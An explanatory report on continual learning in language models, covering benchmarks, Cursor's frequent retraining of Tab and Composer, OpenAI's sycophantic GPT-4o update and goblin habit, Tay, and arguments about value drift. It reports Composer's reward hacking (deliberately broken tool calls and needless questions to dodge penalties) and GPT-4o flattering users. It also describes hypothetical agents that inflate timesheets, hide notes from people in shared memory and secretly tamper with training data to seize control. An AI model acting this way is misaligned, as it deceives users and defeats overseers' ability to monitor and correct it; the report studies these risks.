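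Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is measured on the first task after the environment changes, when a system has only its older experience to draw on. Plasticity is measured on the tasks that follow, when it can learn from new feedback. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with a full transcript had almost no stability, so its gain came mainly from repeated practice under the same conditions. A system that uses a written summary may therefore carry general lessons across a change better than one that uses a transcript, but adapt more slowly.

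### Newer models

The leaderboard's most recent models date from spring 2026. Snorkel AI reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable that June, it used Continual Learning Bench to show that Fable outperformed systems based on Opus and Sonnet. Fable is not on the public leaderboard, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does not list the benchmark among its capability tests.

Anthropic published a similar comparison on Slay the Spire, a card game. Access to saved notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This is some evidence that newer models with frozen weights make better use of notes, but it is the company's own result on one game, and the announcement gives no underlying scores.

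Developers can also train this ability directly. In the *SCLATE* experiments, researchers trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to use its agent software and memory. After training, the model wrote richer notes, and its accuracy on unseen tasks from a simulated office job rose by up to 11.8 percentage points. This training happens before release, so the deployed model can learn from notes without further changes to its weights.

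### Eight methods on one small model

Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested any method that updates weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares such methods with text-based ones, all starting from the same 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The researchers distinguish between a move to a new domain, such as from finance to biology, and a change in the world while the task stays the same.

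For new domains, they trained the model on software tools, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. After every stage they retested all three. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy on domain *j* after stage *i*, and there are *K* stages, they measure forgetting by "backward transfer":

BWT = [1/(*K* − 1)] · Σₖ (*R*_Kₖ − *R*ₖₖ)

The sum includes every stage except the last. If a model scores 70% on finance just after studying it and 45% at the end, the finance stage contributes −25 points.

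Two tests measured how all eight methods handled a changing world. The first used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and, to check for forgetting, facts that stayed the same. It scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, up to a maximum of 1. The second used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its report. The reports contain only weak clues, so the model had to combine many of them.

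| Method | How it learns | New domains | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best | learned finance fast, then lost nearly all of it | best on new facts, but unchanged facts suffered | became worse on future years |
| ACE | edits a playbook of advice | similar, slightly steadier | similar but weaker effects | fitted past years, failed on future ones |
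| SFT | fine-tunes all weights on correct answers | ended below its starting score on at least one domain | new and unchanged facts moved in opposite directions | near chance |
| SDFT | fine-tunes, but stays close to the previous version's answers | only method to end at or above its starting score on all three | damaged unchanged facts | best on future years, reaching about 62% |
| GRPO | uses reinforcement learning to favour the better of several answers | ended below its starting score on at least one domain | small gain without the same damage | became worse on past and future years |
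| SDPO | learns from better and worse answers by its previous version | finance and biology ended above their starting scores | damaged unchanged facts, less than SDFT | held up on future years |
| Cartridges | trains a small add-on while the main weights stay frozen | mostly flat or falling | almost no effect | steady at 55–58% |
| In-place TTT | changes some weights for one input, then resets them | mostly flat or falling | almost no effect | about 47% on average |

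The researchers conclude that text-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. The finance result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the experiment carried only one prompt forward and GEPA rewrote it for biology. GEPA's finance prompt had raised the finance score by almost 40%, and it would still have worked if someone had saved it, since the model's weights never changed. A product could keep a separate prompt for each domain, though it would have to recognise which one to load.

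On facts that had changed, GEPA's score for the new versions reached 0.24 by the last month, the highest of any method. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, but removing the prompt restores the original model. Fine-tuning with SDFT halved the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and undoing that requires an earlier checkpoint. SDFT is supposed to prevent such losses by keeping the model close to its previous version, but that version changes at each stage, so errors may accumulate.

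GRPO's gain averaged only 1.6 points and peaked at 6.2. Because reinforcement learning cannot teach a name that the model never produces, some of the gain may have come from better guesses among familiar answers. None of the eight methods looks facts up in a database, so the test cannot show that changed facts have to go into the weights.

The share-price result in favour of SDFT is also uncertain. Few future years remain towards the end of the sequence, so one unusual year can strongly affect the average. If most shares rose that year, a model could score well above 50% just by predicting "up" too often.

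In a fourth test, closer to ordinary work, agents used a copy of Gmail. An agent might have to create a label, rename it, and apply it to an e-mail. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger agent raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but the fine-tuned model succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The two methods started from different models and different information, so the test does not show which is better.

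The researchers caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might give different results. This caveat matters most for text-based methods, because an 8-billion-weight model is much worse at writing and applying good notes than the models tested on Continual Learning Bench.

### Recall is only part of learning

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests six abilities using questions about news, changes to programming libraries, and users' personal histories. If a library renames a function, for example, a system should be able to recall the new name, stop using the old one, and recognise an indirect reference to the change. It should also be able to combine the change with its existing knowledge of the library, use the new name in a program even when nobody mentions the change, and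 recognise when it has no information about some other change.

The study found common failures in both retrieval and training methods. For example, a retrieval system may store a note that a function was renamed but not fetch it when asked to write a program, because nothing in the request points to that function. Updating the weights removes the need to search, but the model may still fail to apply the fact in a new setting.

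*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tests whether agents can reuse relevant experience without interference from irrelevant experience. It focuses on the choice and order of tasks because recent benchmarks often string tasks together with little analysis of how they relate. The same objection applies to the Qwen3 experiment, whose three domains were chosen to have little in common. That sequence is a good test of forgetting but a poor test of whether earlier work makes later work easier.

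### Where the results agree and clash

The clearest shared finding across the benchmarks is that systems have trouble replacing outdated beliefs. Moving a lesson from a note into the weights does not solve the problem. Agents with full transcripts had this trouble after the database migration, as did fine-tuned models on changed Wikipedia facts and both retrieval and training methods on ImprintBench.

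These benchmarks also show that experience often helps models with frozen weights. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 connected tasks each, working through tasks in sequence usually improves performance, though the gains vary widely between models and domains.

The results conflict on how well text-based learning survives a change of task. GEPA lost its finance skill when it moved to biology, whereas Sonnet with a notepad carried useful lessons from one version of a task to the next. Differences in the tests could explain this. Sonnet is far more capable than the model used with GEPA, and the versions of each task on Continual Learning Bench share a hidden structure, while finance and biology do not. Settling the question would require running text-based methods and weight updates on the same frontier model and the same sequence of tasks.

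### What none of them tests

None of these tests follows a system through months of real work in one job. The closest is the benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026), which has 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays and office rules that change in response to feedback. *SCLATE* used that benchmark for its training experiment. *Continual-ARC* (2026) includes tasks that return after varying gaps, as they do in real jobs. Its review of earlier work found no comparison of memory and weight updates on such tasks.

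The tests also give unusually good feedback. Continual Learning Bench scores each task automatically, so an agent soon learns how well it did. A video editor may hear only that a clip feels slow, or hear nothing until viewers stop watching. *MemoryBench* (2025) used a language model to play users who comment on answers, and existing memory systems made poor use of the comments. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users may bias the results. Personal preferences are the hardest lessons to put into a note, and Asawa said in his talk that they are also very hard to score reliably.

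Full transcripts probably have an advantage on short sequences of tasks. If each task adds the same amount of text and the model processes the whole record once per task, it processes 820 units of text in total over 40 tasks and 80,200 over 400 tasks, nearly 100 times as much. Software can reuse some of the earlier processing, but eventually the transcript no longer fits in the context window and some of it has to be left out.

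Asawa wants to extend the benchmark to hundreds or thousands of tasks, partly to find out whether full transcripts would then do worse and weight updates better. He expects weight updates to win in the long run, but thinks text-based methods will keep improving for another year or two.

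## Deployed systems that were updated from user behaviour

A few companies retrain deployed models on their users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases a retrained model several times a day. Its staff have published an account of how this works and where it went wrong.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The company therefore has a large record of which suggestions users accept and reject, without asking them for ratings.

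Bad suggestions interrupt a programmer's work. Sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will type next, and it should then suggest nothing. One solution is to train a second model to identify and hide suggestions the user is unlikely to accept. Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot apparently did this in 2022. Cursor instead changed the Tab model's weights so that it would make fewer bad suggestions.

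In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of success is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes suggestions above that threshold and otherwise shows nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code.

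The training program changes the weights according to the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

∇*J*(θ) = E[*r* · ∇ log π_θ(*a*|*s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward and θ the weights. π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a*, a suggestion or silence, when the code is in state *s*, and *r* is the reward that follows. Moving the weights in this direction makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. But E must average over the current model's actions, and after an update the recorded suggestions come from an older version. Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint and collects fresh reactions before it updates again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

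The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful, but much narrower than what a human assistant learns from a correction, because a rejection gives the training program a single number and no indication of what the programmer wanted instead.

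### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learns mostly in simulated coding environments. A simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano notes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes recognise that an environment is fake. Training on real use avoids both problems.

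In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

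Cursor calls this "real-time RL", but it is frequent batch updating, because the weights stay fixed between releases. All users share the same weights, so the model cannot adapt to one firm's conventions. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, which could adapt in this way.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the model responded with 10.3% less delay. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. They are probably relative changes, and if so, they are small. For example, if 10% of responses had drawn a complaint before, about 9.7% would do so afterwards. The measures also probably resemble the reward that Cursor trained the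 model to increase, so they are weak evidence that the code got better.

Most of Composer's progress still seems to come from conventional training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2, which had further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The A/B test measured different things, so its gains can't be compared directly with this one.

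By August 2026, the current model was Composer 2.5, and Cursor still said it released an improved checkpoint several times a day. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the same open model it had used for Composer 2. If training restarted from Kimi's weights, the weight changes learned from Composer 2's users did not carry over directly. In that case, what the model had learned from users was lost with the new version unless Cursor reused the recorded interactions.

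A checkpoint every five hours is about 144 updates a month, more than most laboratory studies of forgetting have attempted. Cursor may therefore have some of the best evidence on whether a large model can keep its earlier abilities through a long series of updates, but Jackson and colleagues report no measurements of forgetting. Composer learns from its own outputs, and in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues this caused less forgetting than learning from outside examples.

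### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer learned two kinds of reward hacking from this process. One involved tool calls, the commands by which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward.

Ordinary policy-gradient training could produce the broken calls without any plan by the model, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most proper attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The program has discarded the broken calls, so training does not directly make those less likely, and their share can grow because the probabilities must add up to 100%. On easy tasks,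 proper attempts earn positive rewards and become more likely, so broken calls become rarer. After many updates, the model would break its calls mainly on tasks where it would have failed.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not state how they found the problem.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some of these questions were useful, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. However, a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, even when the model was already asking too much. Without a correction, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function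 to stabilise the editing rate.

This hack could also inflate the share of edits that users keep, which is one of the company's measures of success. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and would keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. If the model edits every time, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it asks a question on every risky request and the user gives up, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share rises from 80% to 90%, although the model has done less useful work. Nothing suggests that this explains the A/B result, but Cursor would have to publish the editing rates for both groups to rule it out.

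### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes the hacking more likely to be caught. The risk is greater because the model trains against the whole product, which can have flaws anywhere from data collection to the reward formula. Hacks are more likely to be caught because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them improve the training system.

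They assume that the reward captures what users want, but both hacks happened because it did not. Users probably disliked the broken tool calls, but the training program discarded those examples. Cursor's staff noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues mention no user complaints.

Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model had started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. The company sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour. Staff who watch for odd behaviour seem to deserve much of the credit for catching hacks, whether the users are real or simulated.

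The claim is more convincing for faults that users can see. A programmer soon undoes an edit that stops the program from running, and the model gets a lower reward. But an edit that adds a security hole may stay in the code for months and count as a success. Tests before release may also miss subtler changes. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it acknowledged that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well.

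Most users now react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. They might also examine each edit less closely, which would make some hacks harder to notice.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

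OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is stronger evidence against relying on users, because users in early tests liked a faulty model. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

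The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked helpful by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

For example, suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, even though it scores lower on the main reward.

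OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. User ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but it is unclear how much.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It later acknowledged this was a mistake.

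Users helped to reveal the problem, but only after OpenAI had released the model to a service with 500 million weekly users. After two days of monitoring how people used the model, including their feedback, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

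Cursor's reward may be less vulnerable to flattery, because whether code stays in a project depends partly on whether it works. Someone praised for a bad business plan may not discover the mistake for a year. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A reward based on long-term satisfaction takes longer to collect, which conflicts with updating a model every few hours.

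OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in an A/B test liked the model.

### How a reward for nerdiness spread

A reward can also change a model's behaviour outside the setting where the developer applies it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. A reward that OpenAI had designed caused the habit, and user ratings played no direct role. But training on users' reactions could cause the same problem.

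After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. The company investigated the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select.

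Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs the model had generated for the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Later training could strengthen the habit if developers used the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the next model would learn to imitate the habit and produce more examples of it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and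 pigeons as related habits.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to tell the model not to mention such creatures in Codex, its coding agent. This instruction became public in Codex's files before OpenAI explained it, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

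Pacchiardi and colleagues use the goblins as an example of how changing one tendency can unexpectedly affect another. Controlled experiments have found that more serious misbehaviour can also spread. The time it took to find the cause is also a concern for systems that are updated often. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November and retired Nerdy in March. In four months, Cursor could release more than 500 checkpoints at a rate of one every five hours.

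### What Tay did and did not learn

It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users, although people often cite it as an AI corrupted by what users taught it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, mainly for Americans aged 18 to 24. On Tay's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), Microsoft promised that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

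Some of Tay's offensive messages were repetitions of what users had typed. Walker (2016) reported that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", which a chatbot with frozen weights could also do. Tay might have learned the others from users, or they might have come from the public data and staff-written material that Microsoft used to build it.

In *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Ingram (2016) called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning, but that does not establish whether its weights changed during use. The software could instead have stored and reused users' phrases. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. The Next Web (2016) pointed out that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

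Tay is therefore poor evidence about the danger of changing weights from use, though it is better evidence of how quickly hostile users can find a weakness that a company has missed. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and tested Tay under a variety of conditions. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people used in China.

Jackson and colleagues do not discuss hostile users in their account of Composer. One person probably has little influence on an update that draws on billions of tokens. An organised group could have more, especially if it aimed to change behaviour that Cursor's tests do not measure.

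### Have large laboratories gone further?

A search of public sources up to December 2026 found no large laboratory that had released a general model whose weights change continuously as people use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment as an active research subject. Fan, Liu and colleagues described a self-editing model in November, but it was a laboratory experiment. According to The Rio Times, they regard the separation between training and use as a limit of current tools.

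The search does not rule out such a model, because companies disclose little about their updates. A laboratory could also use a continually learning model internally without announcing it.

Some smaller companies offer to retrain models for individual customers. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees that had raised $45 million. A customer connects an open model to its product and collects feedback on the model's work. Trajectory's platform then uses this feedback to retrain the model automatically. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use the platform to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. The founders insist that people should keep control of the training.

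This comes closer than Composer to the learning Patel wants, because the feedback can come from one company's own work. But Inc. Russia gives no measurements of how much the models improve or what they forget.

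## Could a model's values change as it learns? The theoretical arguments

Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was asking needless questions and changed its reward. Safety researchers worry about value drift, in which the goals or dispositions that guide a model's behaviour shift after release. Such a shift would be harder to notice than needless questions. A model's "values" here are whatever it consistently favours when its instructions conflict or leave a choice open. Researchers call a model aligned if its values match what its developers intended, and misaligned if they don't.

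Developers mostly align a model before they release it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference keynote, warns that many alignment methods assume a single, fixed base model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (LessWrong, 2026) describes three ways a model that keeps learning could lose the values it had at release: through the rewards it gets for doing its job, through its own reflection, and through contact with other copies of itself. These arguments are largely about systems that nobody has built, so they rely heavily on analogies with people.

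### Learning the wrong lessons from a job

Before release, a developer decides what a model trains on. It can remove practice tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. The LessWrong post argues that continual learning would weaken this control:

1. A model that learns well on the job may get most of its training after release.
2. That training rewards doing the job well, and by default nobody selects the data for its effect on the model's values.
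3. Some jobs reward bad conduct.
4. Training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on others, in ways researchers cannot yet predict.
5. The model will therefore become more like whatever kind of agent scores well at its job, which may not be the kind its developer wanted.

The third premise is familiar from human work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The post also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

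Suppose an agent fills in timesheets for a law firm and inflates one in 100. The inflated ones earn slightly more reward, so each update multiplies the odds of inflating by 1.02. The first update raises the rate from 1% to 1.02%, which no test would detect. After 232 updates, the agent inflates half its timesheets. At Cursor's rate of one update every five hours, that takes 48 days.

The developer could counter this with character training, a form of post-training meant to give a model a stable personality and values. The post suggests doing a little each day before the updated model goes back into use. In the timesheet example, a day's updates multiply the odds by about 1.10, so the daily session would have to cut them by about 9% to keep the rate steady. If nobody knows about the timesheets, that cut has to come from general training in honesty.

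The second premise does not fit every system. Cursor keeps a good deal of control over what Composer learns, despite the reward hacking. The argument applies best to an agent that updates itself at a customer's office, based on whatever that customer rewards.

A reader of the post raised the related danger of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The reply was that wireheading deserved a mention but was less central, because an agent can also hijack its reward in ordinary training and a continual learner need not have access to the signal. Continual learning does make such access more likely, however.

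### Value systematization

A model's values could also change because it thinks about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, including that lying and cruelty are wrong, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This principle settles cases where their intuitions conflicted, but it also overrides some of those intuitions. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie seems useful.

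Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, his term for keeping the values one already has. How an AI would balance the two is unclear. It might combine obedience and human morality into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting", which could be a good result. But if its training had also taught it to appear trustworthy and to form emotional connections with people, it might combine those into the goal of gaining influence over people.

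The argument that continual learning makes this more likely has four steps:

1. A capable agent will sometimes question its goals, because working out how to reach a goal involves asking whether each subgoal is worth pursuing.
2. When its goals conflict, it may settle the conflict by adopting a simpler principle that ranks or replaces them.
3. With memory, the new principle lasts beyond the session.
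4. Nobody can reliably predict which principle it will adopt, so the agent may end up with values its developers would reject.

Suppose an accounting agent has learned to be honest, to protect clients' privacy and to be helpful. A client asks whether his business partner is in financial trouble, and the agent knows the answer from the partner's file. It can't be fully helpful without breaking a confidence. It decides that all three duties exist to leave people better off and that it should do whatever achieves this. This principle may produce a sensible answer today, but if the agent saves it, the agent may use it next month to justify hiding a loss from an anxious client.

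The first step is the weakest, because an agent could examine its methods without ever examining its highest goals. The LessWrong post lists several things that might lead an agent to examine those goals anyway. Its goals might conflict, or human preferences might be unclear, so that following instructions requires working out what people would endorse. Developers may also ask it to reflect. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

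A discovery about the world can also call a value into question. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's welfare. An AI that valued conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness does not exist, and then have to decide what, if anything, still mattered.

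Seth Herd makes a simpler version of this point in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. An agent could keep the same values and still behave very differently after learning something new. If it decides that some animals or AIs count as people, its commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest towards people covers many more beings. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian on learning where meat comes from. Such changes are hard to prevent because developers cannot neatly separate beliefs that change how an agent behaves from those that help it do its job.

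Ngo doubts that AIs will take systematization to extremes. People feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their taste in food, so moral philosophy may be a misleading example. He also thinks early AGIs will probably be more conservative than people, since artificial networks are less constrained by size and data than brains and so have less need to simplify.

He describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. If an AI that values acquiring resources trains only on tasks where the resource is money, it may end up valuing only money. This could help with alignment, because a hidden goal that rarely affects what the model does might disappear during training. A model without that goal is simpler and scores just as well.

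Continual learning weakens one of Ngo's more reassuring arguments. He considers an AI that comes to value high reward for its own sake, and expects this value not to last, because once training stops there is no reward and the value gives no clear guidance. An online learner never stops training, so it would always have a reward to pursue, and this pressure towards other values would be much weaker.

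### Spread between copies

Thousands of copies of a model may be working at once, but today they influence one another mostly through people. The LessWrong post describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to share prompts for calling up the same character in other chats. Copies that shared a memory, or learned from the same weight updates, could influence one another more directly.

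Alex Mallen makes the case for taking this seriously in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. (A meme, in this sense, is an idea that spreads by copying.) His argument is roughly this:

1. Developers will give models long-term memory that many copies share, because it is useful.
2. A few copies will sometimes form long-term goals that require influence over future events.
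3. Such a goal gives a copy a reason to pass it on, since later copies that share the goal will help to achieve it. Most other goals provide no such reason.
4. Goals of this kind will therefore tend to spread, and many of them are dangerous.

In Mallen's example, a model dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. Its response is usually trivial, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant words. Occasionally it writes a note to future copies in memory that people can't read, urging them to improve the situation. Over time the concern grows strong enough to motivate copies to take power over the company, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data of future models. Mallen grants that the original complaint might be justified.

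As in an epidemic, whether a note spreads depends on how many new notes it leads to. Suppose 50 later sessions read each note and 4% of them write a similar one. Each note then leads to two more on average, and a single note leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. If the memory belongs to one user and only ten sessions read each note, the average falls to 0.4 and the chain soon dies out. In effect, Mallen's third premise is that influence-seeking goals raise the percentage of sessions that write a similar note.

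Experiments with today's models suggest that training can pass on unintended traits. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises work by Owain Evans in which a model taught to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model, as copies of a deployed model do. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers removed every case of the teacher acting on them.

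These results make accidental spread through shared weight updates plausible. They support Mallen's argument less strongly, because the owl-loving model was not trying to recruit others. He calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples of it yet. He also notes that some forms of online training would be a poor way for a model to pass on its values. If people's ratings determine what the model learns, a copy can't simply leave a message for its successors.

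### How the three could combine

Each kind of change makes the others more likely. The law firm's agent learns from its rewards to inflate timesheets, which conflicts with the honesty it had at release. It reflects on the conflict and decides that what matters is the firm's income. It saves this as advice in a memory it shares with copies of itself at other firms. Those copies begin to inflate bills too, although their own clients never rewarded them for it.

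The three steps are therefore not independent, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were would understate the risk of the whole sequence. But the sequence can fail at any step. If memories are private, the advice stays at one firm, and if the memory is readable, an auditor could find a note that income comes first.

### What makes drift more or less serious

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates, where something limits the total change, from unbounded updates, which can move a model any distance from the checkpoint that testers examined. Keeping each update small, as in SDFT, does not bound the total change, because many small steps in one direction can add up.

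A developer can limit drift by restoring the tested checkpoint at intervals. In the timesheet example, restoring it monthly would keep inflation to about 15% or less, and restoring it weekly would keep it below 2%. But each restoration also erases the legitimate lessons the agent has learned about the firm, so the developer has to choose how much useful learning to give up for safety.

Whether people can read the updates matters most for reflection. A person or another model can find a principle written in a text file, but the same principle stored in the weights would show up only in the agent's behaviour. Readable updates can still be unsafe. A respondent to the survey in *Perspectives on continual learning* pointed out that there may be too much text for people to review, and Mallen adds that models could easily hide messages in text that looks innocent. Some updates that are not text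 may also be partly readable. For example, the add-ons that Cartridges trains could correspond to specific pieces of text.

A change in values can spread further when copies of a model share what they learn. If each user's copy has a private memory, most drift stays with that user, but the copies drift in different ways, so the developer has many distinct agents to monitor.

These are all matters of degree, and a method can be safer in one respect but riskier in another. Notes are generally safer than weight updates because people can read and delete them, but they are also easier to copy. The LessWrong post describes a scenario in which an agent reproduces itself, without having to steal any weights, by copying the files that define its personality and starting new agents with them. The post still treats unreadable shared memory as the greater concern.

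According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. They might use these agents internally for difficult research and release tested snapshots. But if someone released a much more capable open model with unbounded updates, other companies would be under pressure to follow.

### Does random change lead to dangerous goals?

The three arguments describe changes with a definite cause. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a more general idea in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025). Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis says that an aligned system will drift into misalignment after enough modifications of almost any kind, even if developers keep using fixed, unreliable tests to select for good behaviour.

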